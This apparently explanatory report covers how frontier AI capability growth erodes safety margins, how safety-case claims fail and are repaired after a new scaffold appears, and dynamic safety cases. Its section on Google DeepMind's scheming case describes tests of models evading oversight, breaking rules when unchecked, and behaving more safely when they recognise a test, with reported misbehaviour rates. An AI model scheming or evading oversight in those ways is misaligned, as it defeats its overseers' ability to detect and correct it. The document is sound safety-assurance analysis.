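Every scaffold gets the same tasks, and the agent continues through all its rounds even after it passes. The tester then checks whether a richer scaffold lets the model solve tasks it couldn't solve before, or only helps it solve the same ones sooner. Repeating the experiment every few months with the newest scaffolds would show how quickly they extend what the model can do.

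Without such data, nobody can say whether a released model typically makes most of its gains in the first weeks or keeps improving for years, or whether dangerous abilities grow as fast as scores on ordinary benchmarks. Buhl and colleagues' sketched allowance for a year of gains from scaffolds and prompting is therefore based on judgement, and could be far too small or needlessly large depending on the model.

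### How fast new models overtake old ones

The frontier trend is much better documented. METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure. Researchers time skilled humans on a set of software tasks, have a model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the model's success rate to the human completion time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate for the model. A five-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of tasks that take skilled humans about five hours, and the model may finish them much faster or slower.

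Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. The pace then increased. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks since late 2024, and has its own series for cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in a target system.

| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time |
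|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, 2019 to 2025 | 50% | Just over 6 months |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |
| AISI's cyber tasks, as estimated in November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI's cyber tasks, as estimated in February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both cyber trends by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tests had become too easy. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, although both had only 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold. AISI keeps the token limit to compare models over time, and because without it the success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The series therefore understates what each model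 could do for a user with a larger token budget.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new version of METR's measurements, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A short doubling time is therefore a better guide for a safety argument about exploiting software, where success is easy to check, than for one about choosing a research direction.

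Horizons on real work may be far shorter than those extrapolated from benchmark scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the extrapolated horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use their companies' models. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This is a serious objection to using benchmark horizons to judge what models can do in ordinary jobs. It is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker can pick the tasks that suit the model.

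#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Some sceptics thought the company had exaggerated the danger. In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and distinguished two skills that an attacker needs: finding a weakness in software and writing an exploit for it.

To compare models' exploitation ability, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and measured each model against the linear trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Several people had reported that the two models were about equal. Epoch AI attributes those reports partly to tests of the weaker internal checkpoint and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored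 near the maximum.

The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded weaknesses rated high or critical was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the rise may be due to this spending as much as to the model's skill. In curl, a heavily audited open-source program, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than the AI tools the project had used before. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses, and that the newer model probably improves on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which weaknesses are severe.

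A single figure for "cyber capability" would hide this difference. If a safety argument claims that a model cannot write working exploits, a jump in that ability matters a great deal to the argument for the model's successor. A claim that a model cannot find weaknesses may have been doubtful for some time before Mythos Preview appeared.

#### The pace at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power and use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

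The main published measure of capability growth is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, which may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models are.

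Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also draws on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but he reads the internal models as ruling that explanation out.

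METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be speeding up researchers' work perhaps tenfold to double the overall pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments. If better models speed up research again, the gains could compound. This projection comes from a simple economic model, but it is a reason not to assume that this year's doubling time will hold next year.

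### How risk can fall while capability rises

A model's risk depends on more than its capability. An exploit is much less useful to attackers once the organisations using the software have fixed the weakness, and the same models that help attackers can help defenders fix weaknesses faster. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part in Project Glasswing, said frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. If defenders get a model early and act on what it finds, releasing it later may carry less risk than releasing it on the day its developer first tested it.

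The defensive benefit of finding software weaknesses depends on how quickly people install the fixes. Epoch AI expects that if capabilities like those of Mythos Preview became widely available, organisations would have to patch their software much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. A deployer that counts on better defences therefore needs evidence that its users' likely targets have applied the fixes, since a long list of newly discovered weaknesses could equally mean that attackers have more targets for a while.

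A model's marginal risk can also fall when other models offer the same help. The security start-up AISLE says that some small open models can recognise several of the weaknesses Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. To the extent that this is true, withholding one model prevents less harm than it seems to. But recognising a weakness that somebody has already located is probably easier than finding it in a large body of code, so the small models may not be a full substitute.

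Substitutes for a model's capabilities can appear soon after its release. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones, so a capability that only one American company offers at release might be available from a Chinese developer within a year. The original model would then add less risk than it did at first, but the total risk may be higher because more people can get the same help and some of the new suppliers may have weaker safeguards.

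### How long a safety margin lasts

A deployer can use the frontier trend to estimate how long a safety margin will last. Suppose that the best model now has a time horizon of h hours, that risk becomes unacceptable at H hours, and that the horizon doubles every d months. After t months the horizon is

h × 2^(t/d)

Setting this equal to H and solving for t gives

t = d × log2(H/h)

If the horizon is now 4 hours (h) and doubles every 4 months (d), the margin below 16 hours (H) lasts 4 × log2(16/4) = 8 months. The result means little unless h and H refer to the same kind of task, the same success rate and the same token budget.

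The formula also shows how large a margin must be to last until the next review. For reviews every three to six months, the table gives the smallest ratio of H to h that would last through each interval.

| Doubling time | Ratio needed for 3 months | Ratio needed for 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 8 |

In the example the ratio is 4. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon would be about 11 hours at a six-month review, leaving two months to respond. If progress then became twice as fast, in line with METR's central estimate for Anthropic, and the horizon kept pace with the index that METR used, the doubling time would be two months. The margin would then run out after four months, two months before a six-month review. A three-month review would leave one month to respond. At 1.3 times the old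 pace, the margin would last about six months, and at 3 times the old pace, less than three months. These figures are a rough conversion, because METR's estimate concerns an index of benchmarks and the four-month doubling time already includes part of the faster period.

A sudden jump is worse than a steady acceleration because it uses up part of the margin at once. Cotra gives an example from METR's software tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. On a four-month doubling time, that increase should have taken five months. If the same 2.4-fold jump happened on the first day of the example, the horizon would go from 4 hours to 9.6 and the 8-month margin would shrink to less than 3. A seven-month jump, like the one Epoch AI found in exploitation, would leave one month. A 13-month jump, the upper end of Epoch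 AI's interval, would use up the whole margin.

Forecasts give limited protection against rapid changes in capability. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and within weeks Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of half that. But the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true increase could have been very small or very large. Reviews can also lag behind changes in capability. In November, METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that models from mid-July had plausibly already crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

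Some inputs to the formula are more uncertain than others. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the true value of h in the example were 9.2 hours, the margin would last about three months. The error largely cancels out if H comes from the same set of timed tasks, but not if H comes from, say, an expert's guess at how long a real attack would take.

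Increases in time horizon by the same ratio may not be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a human 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A margin at short horizons could disappear much sooner than the formula predicts.

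All of this concerns a series of models, each newly trained. The formula fits a single released model poorly, because no doubling time is known for such a model and there is no particular reason to expect steady exponential growth. Its gains are more likely to come in steps, when somebody builds a better scaffold or pays for a larger token budget, and its fixed weights may limit the total gain. It is therefore more useful to compare the ratio H/h with the size of the steps. If testers measured 4 hours with a small token budget, and a larger budget multiplies the horizon by six, as in AISI's experiment, the model passes 16 hours as soon as a user pays for the extra tokens. If the testers had measured 4 hours with the larger budget, the model might stay below 16 hours for years.

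A scheduled review of a fixed model does little unless it includes new testing. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* observes that company frameworks mostly call for reassessment after training events, such as a finished round of further training. A better scaffold built by an outsider could therefore go unexamined until the next scheduled review. If the deployer used that review to rerun its original tests on the same weights, with the newest scaffolds and a larger budget, it would learn how much of its safety margin was left. Publishing the results would also give other deployers some of the dated measurements they now lack.

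## Which claims fail when a new capability appears, and how are they repaired?

When a deployer retests a released model with a better scaffold, the model may do something the safety argument said it could not. The deployer then has to find out how much of the argument still holds, because other claims may depend on the false one, and claims about different subjects may depend on the same tests.

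A revision takes seven steps:

1. Confirm the finding.
2. Locate every claim that depends on it.
3. Classify the damage to each claim.
4. Choose a repair.
5. Gather the evidence that the repair needs.
6. Decide whether the model can stay in use, and on what terms.
7. Record what changed and why.

An invented example shows the steps in use. A company sells access to a model, and its safety case claims that the model cannot break into a small company's network without human help. In testing, the model failed all 50 attempts at a simulated attack of this kind. The company inferred its claim from this result by assuming that its testers tried at least as hard as attackers would, and that the finished product would give the model no affordances it lacked in the tests. The company relied on the same testers and scaffold to claim that the model cannot write malware that evades detection, and that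 it cannot run a phishing campaign by itself.

Four months after release, a university group builds a new scaffold and sends it to the company before publishing it. With this scaffold, the model completes the attack in 6 of 50 attempts.

### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by the part they apply to.

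| Target | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | Rebutting | The model completes an attack that the case says it cannot complete |
| An inference | Undercutting | The 50 failures are real, but the scaffold was so poor that even a capable model would have failed |
| A source of evidence | Undermining | A fault in the simulated network made the attack impossible, so the failures mean nothing |

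Authors use these names differently. For example, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby use "undercutting" in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) for evidence too weak to justify confidence in a claim. A deployer's records will be clearer if they state what each defeater attacks.

The target also determines what the deployer should do next. If there is good evidence against a claim, the deployer has to drop or change it. If an inference fails, the claim may still be true, and a better test could restore its support. If a source is untrustworthy, the deployer has to discard the evidence and check whatever else came from that source.

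The new scaffold creates two of these problems. Its six successes contradict the claim about network attacks. They also invalidate an inference the company made in several places, from "our testers failed" to "the model cannot do it".

### Confirming the finding

The new result may have defeaters too. The company should first check that the university group tested the version on sale. This check is harder for a downstream deployer, because the developer may update the underlying model without notice, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out.

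The company should then read the transcripts of the six successes, in case the model found the solution online or exploited a fault in the simulation. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cyber challenges, two of them through unintended shortcuts. Google DeepMind's experts read the transcripts, decided that the model could probably have solved both as intended, and counted them. This was the cautious choice, because a deployer that discards every questionable success will keep an inability claim for too long.

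A single real success refutes the claim that the model cannot carry out the attack. Comparing the 0 successes with the old scaffold to the 6 with the new one helps identify what made the difference. If the two scaffolds were equally good, all six successes would come from the new one only about 1 time in 75, so the scaffold probably matters.

The company also has to rule out a new tool as the cause. If the group had used a web search feature added after release, the company could test the old scaffold with search and the new one without it. If the model succeeded only with search, that would suggest the assumption about affordances had failed, and removing the feature might be enough. In the example, the group used only a command line, which the original testers also had, so the fault lies in the elicitation.

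### How doubt spreads through the case

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method has rules for tracing such damage. Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied them to Goemans and colleagues' cyber template in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). Investigators must either refute a defeater, after which they can ignore it, or sustain it and change the system or the argument. A sustained defeater makes a claim false if it contradicts the claim exactly, and unsupported if it only raises a doubt. Until the investigation is finished, the claim and every claim above it count as unsupported.

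Applied to the example, the rules give this result:

| Part of the case | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model failed 50 times with the original scaffold | True | This is a record of what happened |
| The model cannot carry out the network attack | False | It succeeded six times |
| The testers tried as hard as attackers would | Unsupported | Outsiders did better, so attackers might too |
| The product adds no affordances | Supported | The new scaffold used no extra tools |
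| The model cannot write malware that evades detection | Unsupported | Same testers and scaffold |
| The model cannot run a phishing campaign by itself | Unsupported | Same testers and scaffold |
| Thieves cannot easily steal the weights | Supported | Separate security audits |
| Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Unsupported | It depends on the claims above |

The finding refutes one claim about what the model can do and removes the support for two others. The assumption about the testers becomes false once the group publishes its scaffold, because any attacker can then use it. If the company's biology tests used the old scaffold, the biology part of the safety case is also in doubt. A search for claims about hacking would miss this, so the company needs a record of which scaffold and testers each claim relies on.

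Shared tests also affect any calculation of confidence. Suppose the company was 95 per cent confident in each of the three claims about attacks. If the claims failed independently, the chance of all three being wrong would be about 1 in 8,000. If the only doubt was whether the elicitation was good enough, they would all be wrong together, and the chance would be 1 in 20.

Barrett and colleagues tried two ways of combining confidence in separate claims. One multiplies the probabilities, which assumes the claims are independent. The other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1, which gives a lower limit on overall confidence even when claims fail together. For a small, seven-component part of the template, both methods required about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component to reach 95 per cent overall. Neither method is much use as a pass mark, because a more thorough case has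 more components and so gets a lower score. They are more useful for showing which doubts reduce overall confidence the most.

The company now has several claims to retest, perhaps more than it can handle at once. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how likely investigators are to sustain them, how much they would harm the top claim and how much work they would take to resolve. To estimate the likelihoods, they used a panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. The panel put the chance of a valid objection to the template at 62 per cent for limited knowledge of later enhancements and 73 per cent for attackers having better datasets than the testers. Repeated runs gave similar answers, so the panel was consistent, but the researchers had checked its accuracy on 100 general forecasting questions, which are not much like questions about a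 safety case.

### Choosing a repair

#### A narrower claim

The company might keep an inability argument by claiming less, for instance that the model cannot break into a network with active defenders. The company would need a new, harder test to support that claim.

Google DeepMind did something similar with Gemini 3 Pro. The model's score of 11 out of 12 put it above the company's alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. The company then tested the model on 13 new challenges that each simulated a whole attack. It completed none of them, and the company concluded that it was still below the dangerous level. Google DeepMind had commissioned the harder challenges because it expected the old set to become too easy, so it was not just looking for a test the model would fail. But an attacker who can link the stages of an attack may still benefit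 from a model that is good at the individual stages. The company kept its cyber safeguards in place, so it was not relying only on the model's inability to complete whole attacks.

#### Narrower use

A deployer can also restrict who uses the model and what they may do with it. The company in the example could offer its cyber features only to verified security staff, or limit how long the model can work on one task.

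This works best when the dangerous ability depends on something the deployer supplies, such as a tool, because removing it is easy to do and to check. In the example, the scaffold runs on the customer's own computer, and the company sees only the requests that reach its servers. Banning the scaffold in the terms of service would have little effect on criminals. The company would need evidence that its identity checks keep them out, and would then largely be making a safeguard argument.

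#### Safeguards

For a safeguard argument, the company has to estimate how often someone would succeed:

expected successes = malicious attempts × bypass rate × success rate after a bypass

Suppose there are 1,000 malicious attempts a year, 1 per cent get past the safeguards, and 12 per cent of those succeed, as in 6 of the 50 trials. That gives 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.12 = 1.2 successful attacks a year. If the company's limit is 0.1 a year, the safeguards can let through at most 0.1 / (1,000 × 0.12), or about 0.08 per cent of attempts. Safeguards that stop 99 per cent of attempts would let through about 12 times as many as the limit allows.

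The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| True success rate is 4.5% (lower end of the 95% interval for 6 in 50) | 0.45 |
| True success rate is 24% (upper end) | 2.4 |
| A jailbreak spreads, and the bypass rate rises to 10% | 12 |
| Ten attempts come from experts who always get past the safeguards and then succeed half the time; the rest are blocked | 5 |

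In the last row the average bypass rate is still 1 per cent. The average is misleading because the people who are best at evading safeguards are probably also better at carrying out the attack. Testing the safeguards with ordinary users' jailbreaks would miss this correlation.

Other errors could make the estimate too high. A real network may have defenders, which the simulation lacked. A long attack also involves many requests, which gives the monitoring system many chances to detect it. The new scaffold might make detection harder by splitting the attack into requests that look harmless, so the company should test its safeguards with the scaffold running.

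Showing that the bypass rate is below 0.08 per cent is also hard. To be 95 per cent confident, testers would need to make about 3,600 attempts with no bypasses, and those attempts would have to be as good as real attackers'. The company might find it easier to reduce the other two numbers, for example by closing suspicious accounts early so that attackers can make fewer attempts.

#### Marginal risk

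The company could run the new scaffold on a competitor's model. If that model succeeds in 5 of 50 attempts and has weaker safeguards, attackers lose little when the company withdraws its own model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows this reasoning for misuse, listing the capabilities and safeguards of other public models among the factors Google DeepMind may consider when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

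The scaffold has improved both models, so comparing them hides the rise in total risk. If each company cites the other's model as a reason not to act, neither has to. The argument is more convincing when the company compares the current risk with the risk before the scaffold appeared, and when it is willing to strengthen its safeguards even if its competitor does not.

#### Withdrawal

Taking the model off the market requires no estimate of how many attackers there are or how skilled they are. It also deprives every legitimate customer of the model, including those who use it to defend networks.

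A safety case that relies on withdrawing the model needs evidence that the company would do it. Goemans and colleagues' template allows seven days after a new kind of attack appears: one to detect it, five to revise the case and one to take the model offline. The template lists the money companies lose by shutting a product down as one of its defeaters, or reasons the argument could fail. A successful drill shows that staff know how to take the model offline, but not that executives would order it.

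For the company in the example, it looks best to limit the cyber features to verified customers and strengthen the safeguards for everyone else. A marginal-risk comparison could support the decision but should not be the main reason for it. If the company cannot get the bypass rate or the number of attempts low enough, it should withdraw the model.

### New evidence, the decision and the record

After the repair, the company needs tests of its identity checks and safeguards instead of another 50 attempts at the same simulation. It also has to retest the malware and phishing claims with the new scaffold. If the model fails at those tasks, the two claims regain some support, though the company now has good reason to allow a larger safety margin for later improvements.

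The people who wrote the safety case may be too ready to accept the repair. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the writers first look for defeaters themselves, then ask colleagues who did not work on the case, and finally bring in outsiders. At each stage the challengers try to find faults, which balances the writers' wish to show that the product is safe.

Some doubts will remain, and Assurance 2.0 allows a case to contain minor ones as long as someone assesses the risk and accepts it. Barrett and colleagues found this difficult for new kinds of cyberattack. The template uses monitoring to deal with these, but monitoring may miss an attack nobody has seen before, and nobody can estimate the risk of an attack nobody has thought of. They suggest relying more on resilience, meaning the ability to limit the damage and recover.

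Whoever makes the decision should leave a record that later reviewers can check. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form, with fields for the reason behind a defeater, the assumptions used in judging it and its possible impact on the argument. The reason matters most when the deployer dismisses a defeater, because reviewers can then examine the reasoning. Reviewers can use the assumptions to tell when to reopen the decision. In the example, the company might record that it based its estimate on 1,000 malicious attempts a year. If its monitoring later detects 3,000, the estimate triples, and reviewers can see from the record that the decision needs another look.

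### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

A real safety case shows how hard these steps are when the original argument leaves things out. In May 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The argument has two parts:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
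- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth is the ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out and use facts about one's own deployment. The threats were sabotage of code, research and decisions inside the company. The first part of the argument compared the AI with employees. The researchers reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need the same skill to do so.

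For the second part, they used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can work faster by breaking rules, but it loses points if occasional checks catch it. In one awareness test, the model must give a long answer, which requires noticing and changing a setting that limits it to short ones. Google DeepMind later ran most of these tests on Gemini 3 Pro, which passed 3 of 11 awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests.

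#### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) critiques the safety case using the Assurance 2.0 method. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They set out to show that the system was unsafe. They read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, then drew up a model of the system, looked for ways it could cause harm, went through the argument claim by claim and wrote three opposing arguments. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, so the review was partly a demonstration of his own work, but readers can check most of its objections without accepting the method.

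The reviewers' main counter-examples concern the comparison with employees. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone with the right access made one bad change without needing to hide anything, and ordinary controls failed to stop it.

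These examples are less decisive than the reviewers suggest. Both were accidents, while Google DeepMind's paper was about deliberate, hidden sabotage. The reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident, and Knight Capital's loss was below that threshold. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that one approved change can cause enormous damage, and a scheming model with the same access might need very little stealth to make such a change. The case's top claim, that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", was also broader than its argument because it was not limited to scheming.

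The objections to the evidence are stronger. Nine of the eleven awareness tests required the same insight, that the model must edit a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model failed at these particular kinds of task, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment. Google DeepMind had acknowledged that better scaffolds might change the results. The cyber claim in the invented example failed because of this same weakness.

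#### What the case left out

Google DeepMind did not describe the system that its safety case covered. It was unclear whether "the model" included scaffolds, memory and tools, or whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers wrote their own description with eleven components, including the scaffold, the memory, the monitors and the people who approve the model's work. They thought the tests covered only one component, the language model. The other components could supply some of what the language model lacked. A system prompt or stored notes could give it information about its situation, and a scaffold could combine steps that each look harmless into a harmful sequence. Without a description of the system, nobody can tell whether the safety case still applies after a memory is added.

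The validity conditions were also vague. They covered "immediate successors" within four months but set no measurable limit on how much more capable these could be. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues set part of the limit at further training that uses over 10 per cent of the original training compute. A limit was especially important here because Google DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe. Planning and awareness of its surroundings, for example, make a model more useful as an agent.

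The case also did not list events that would require a new evaluation. The reviewers suggested listing model updates, jumps in capability, changes in who uses the model or for what, and new information about threats. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on the release or had published it purely as research. Some of these omissions are easier to excuse if it was research. The reviewers said the gaps reflected the state of the field and praised the company for publishing enough to make a review possible.

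Google DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but it does not appear to have published a reply. Ten days before the review's date, the company issued a new version of its safety framework, which adds a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches that level, Google DeepMind will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal uses. The company can accept that risk if its safeguards are good enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The framework therefore provides two replacements for the inability argument before that argument fails.

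The second replacement depends on evidence about the model's dispositions. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports misbehaviour in about 2 to 3 per cent of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8 per cent when an automated auditor tried harder to provoke it. Gemini 3 models also produced noticeably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models. The models sometimes recognised that a scenario was a test and usually behaved more safely when they did, so these rates may understate how often the models would misbehave in similar real situations.

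## What do dynamic safety case methods add?

The company in the invented example learned of its problem only because a university group sent it the new scaffold, and it then had to work out by hand which claims depended on the old one. Dynamic safety case methods aim to make this work more routine. Engineers link claims in the safety case to data from the system in use, so that when the data changes, they can see which claims to review. They keep revising the case for as long as the system operates.

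### Origins in aviation and automated driving

Standards for safety-critical systems required safety cases to be revised long before the term "dynamic safety case" was in use. An older paper, *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, criticizes these standards for offering little advice on how to make the revisions. One change can have a "ripple effect" on requirements, arguments and evidence, which engineers had trouble tracing through poorly structured documents.

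Traditional practice also discouraged revision. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the traditional view that a safety argument exists to get a system approved for service, and that if it needs updating afterwards, it was invalid to begin with. This view suits a system whose design and surroundings hardly change, but it fits a frontier model poorly because people keep finding new ways to use the same weights.

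Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed an alternative and illustrated it with an aviation system. Through-life assurance means maintaining the justification for a system's safety from its design to its retirement. They wanted to turn this principle into a working procedure. Habli, in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, a later set of slides, describes a cycle of four activities:

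- Identify: engineers look for sources of doubt in the argument and choose something measurable for each.
- Monitor: they collect data on those quantities.
- Analyse: they check the data against thresholds and adjust their confidence in the claims.
- Respond: they change the system, the safety case or both.

Software can handle part of the response by following update rules. In one of Habli's examples, an argument assumes that traffic density stays below a certain level. If density rises above that level, the software removes the parts of the argument that depend on the assumption. In another, the software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence when confidence falls. Calling in an engineer seems better for frontier models, because deciding whether a new scaffold undermines a claim takes judgement.

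UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, brought similar ideas into automated driving. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the standard counts a system as safe if its remaining risk is acceptable by the safety case's own definition. The people who write the case therefore have a lot of freedom to define "safe". The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities with thresholds. Aviation had used such indicators for many years (Denney and Pai, *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, 2024). UL 4600 links each one to a particular claim in the safety case.

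### How an indicator reopens a claim

An indicator needs a metric, a threshold and what Denney and Pai call an exposure, the period or number of events over which someone takes the measurement. The invented company could use one to check its assumption that criminals make no more than 1,000 attempts a year to misuse its model:

1. The company attaches the indicator to the claim that there are at most 1,000 malicious attempts a year.
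2. It defines the metric as the number of attempts per quarter that its monitoring flags and its staff confirm.
3. It sets the threshold at 250.
4. It records each count along with the version of the product in use at the time.
5. At the end of the quarter, it compares the count with the threshold. Suppose the count is 750.
6. It reopens the claim, treats every claim above it as unsupported, and looks for the cause.

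A count below 250 would be much weaker evidence, because monitoring misses some attempts and the true number could still be too high. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) finds the same asymmetry in UL 4600. Under the standard's definition, a breach means the claim is false, but a claim can be false without a breach.

#### Leading and lagging indicators

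Lagging indicators count events that have already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators measure things that tend to come before serious harm, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. Ratiu and colleagues report that UL 4600 does not let a manufacturer rely on lagging indicators alone. The standard also strongly recommends comparing predictions based on leading indicators with later data from lagging indicators, and recalibrating the leading indicators accordingly.

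Comparing leading indicators with actual outcomes is hard for the severe harms that frontier models might cause. A large fleet of cars has enough minor accidents to show whether an indicator predicts anything, but a deployer that makes a catastrophe extremely unlikely should never see the outcome it is trying to predict. It can measure how many test jailbreaks get past a filter, but it has to rely on reasoning to connect that number to the harm.

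#### After a breach

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, want engineers to find the root cause of a breach before they decide what to change. Their example is an automated truck that must bring itself to a safe state in heavy snow because it isn't designed to drive in those conditions. The indicator is how often the truck fails to detect snowfall.

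If a breach shows only that the engineers chose the wrong threshold, they recalibrate it. But if trucks are driving through snow they can't handle, the company has to improve the sensors or restrict where the trucks operate, and change the structure of the argument to match. Sometimes the fault lies in the general template the engineers used to build the argument, and they correct that too so that later projects don't repeat the mistake.

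Recalibration usually takes less work than any other response, so it is the most tempting. A deployer that loosens a threshold after a breach should have evidence, other than the breach itself, that the old threshold was wrong.

#### Practical drift

Denney and Pai use an invented example to show how small changes can add up. An aircraft uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line of a runway, and a protective system has to disengage the network when the network goes wrong. In 32 tests before approval, the protective system worked 24 times, or 75 per cent. An indicator sets a limit of 2 failures in 10 taxi operations.

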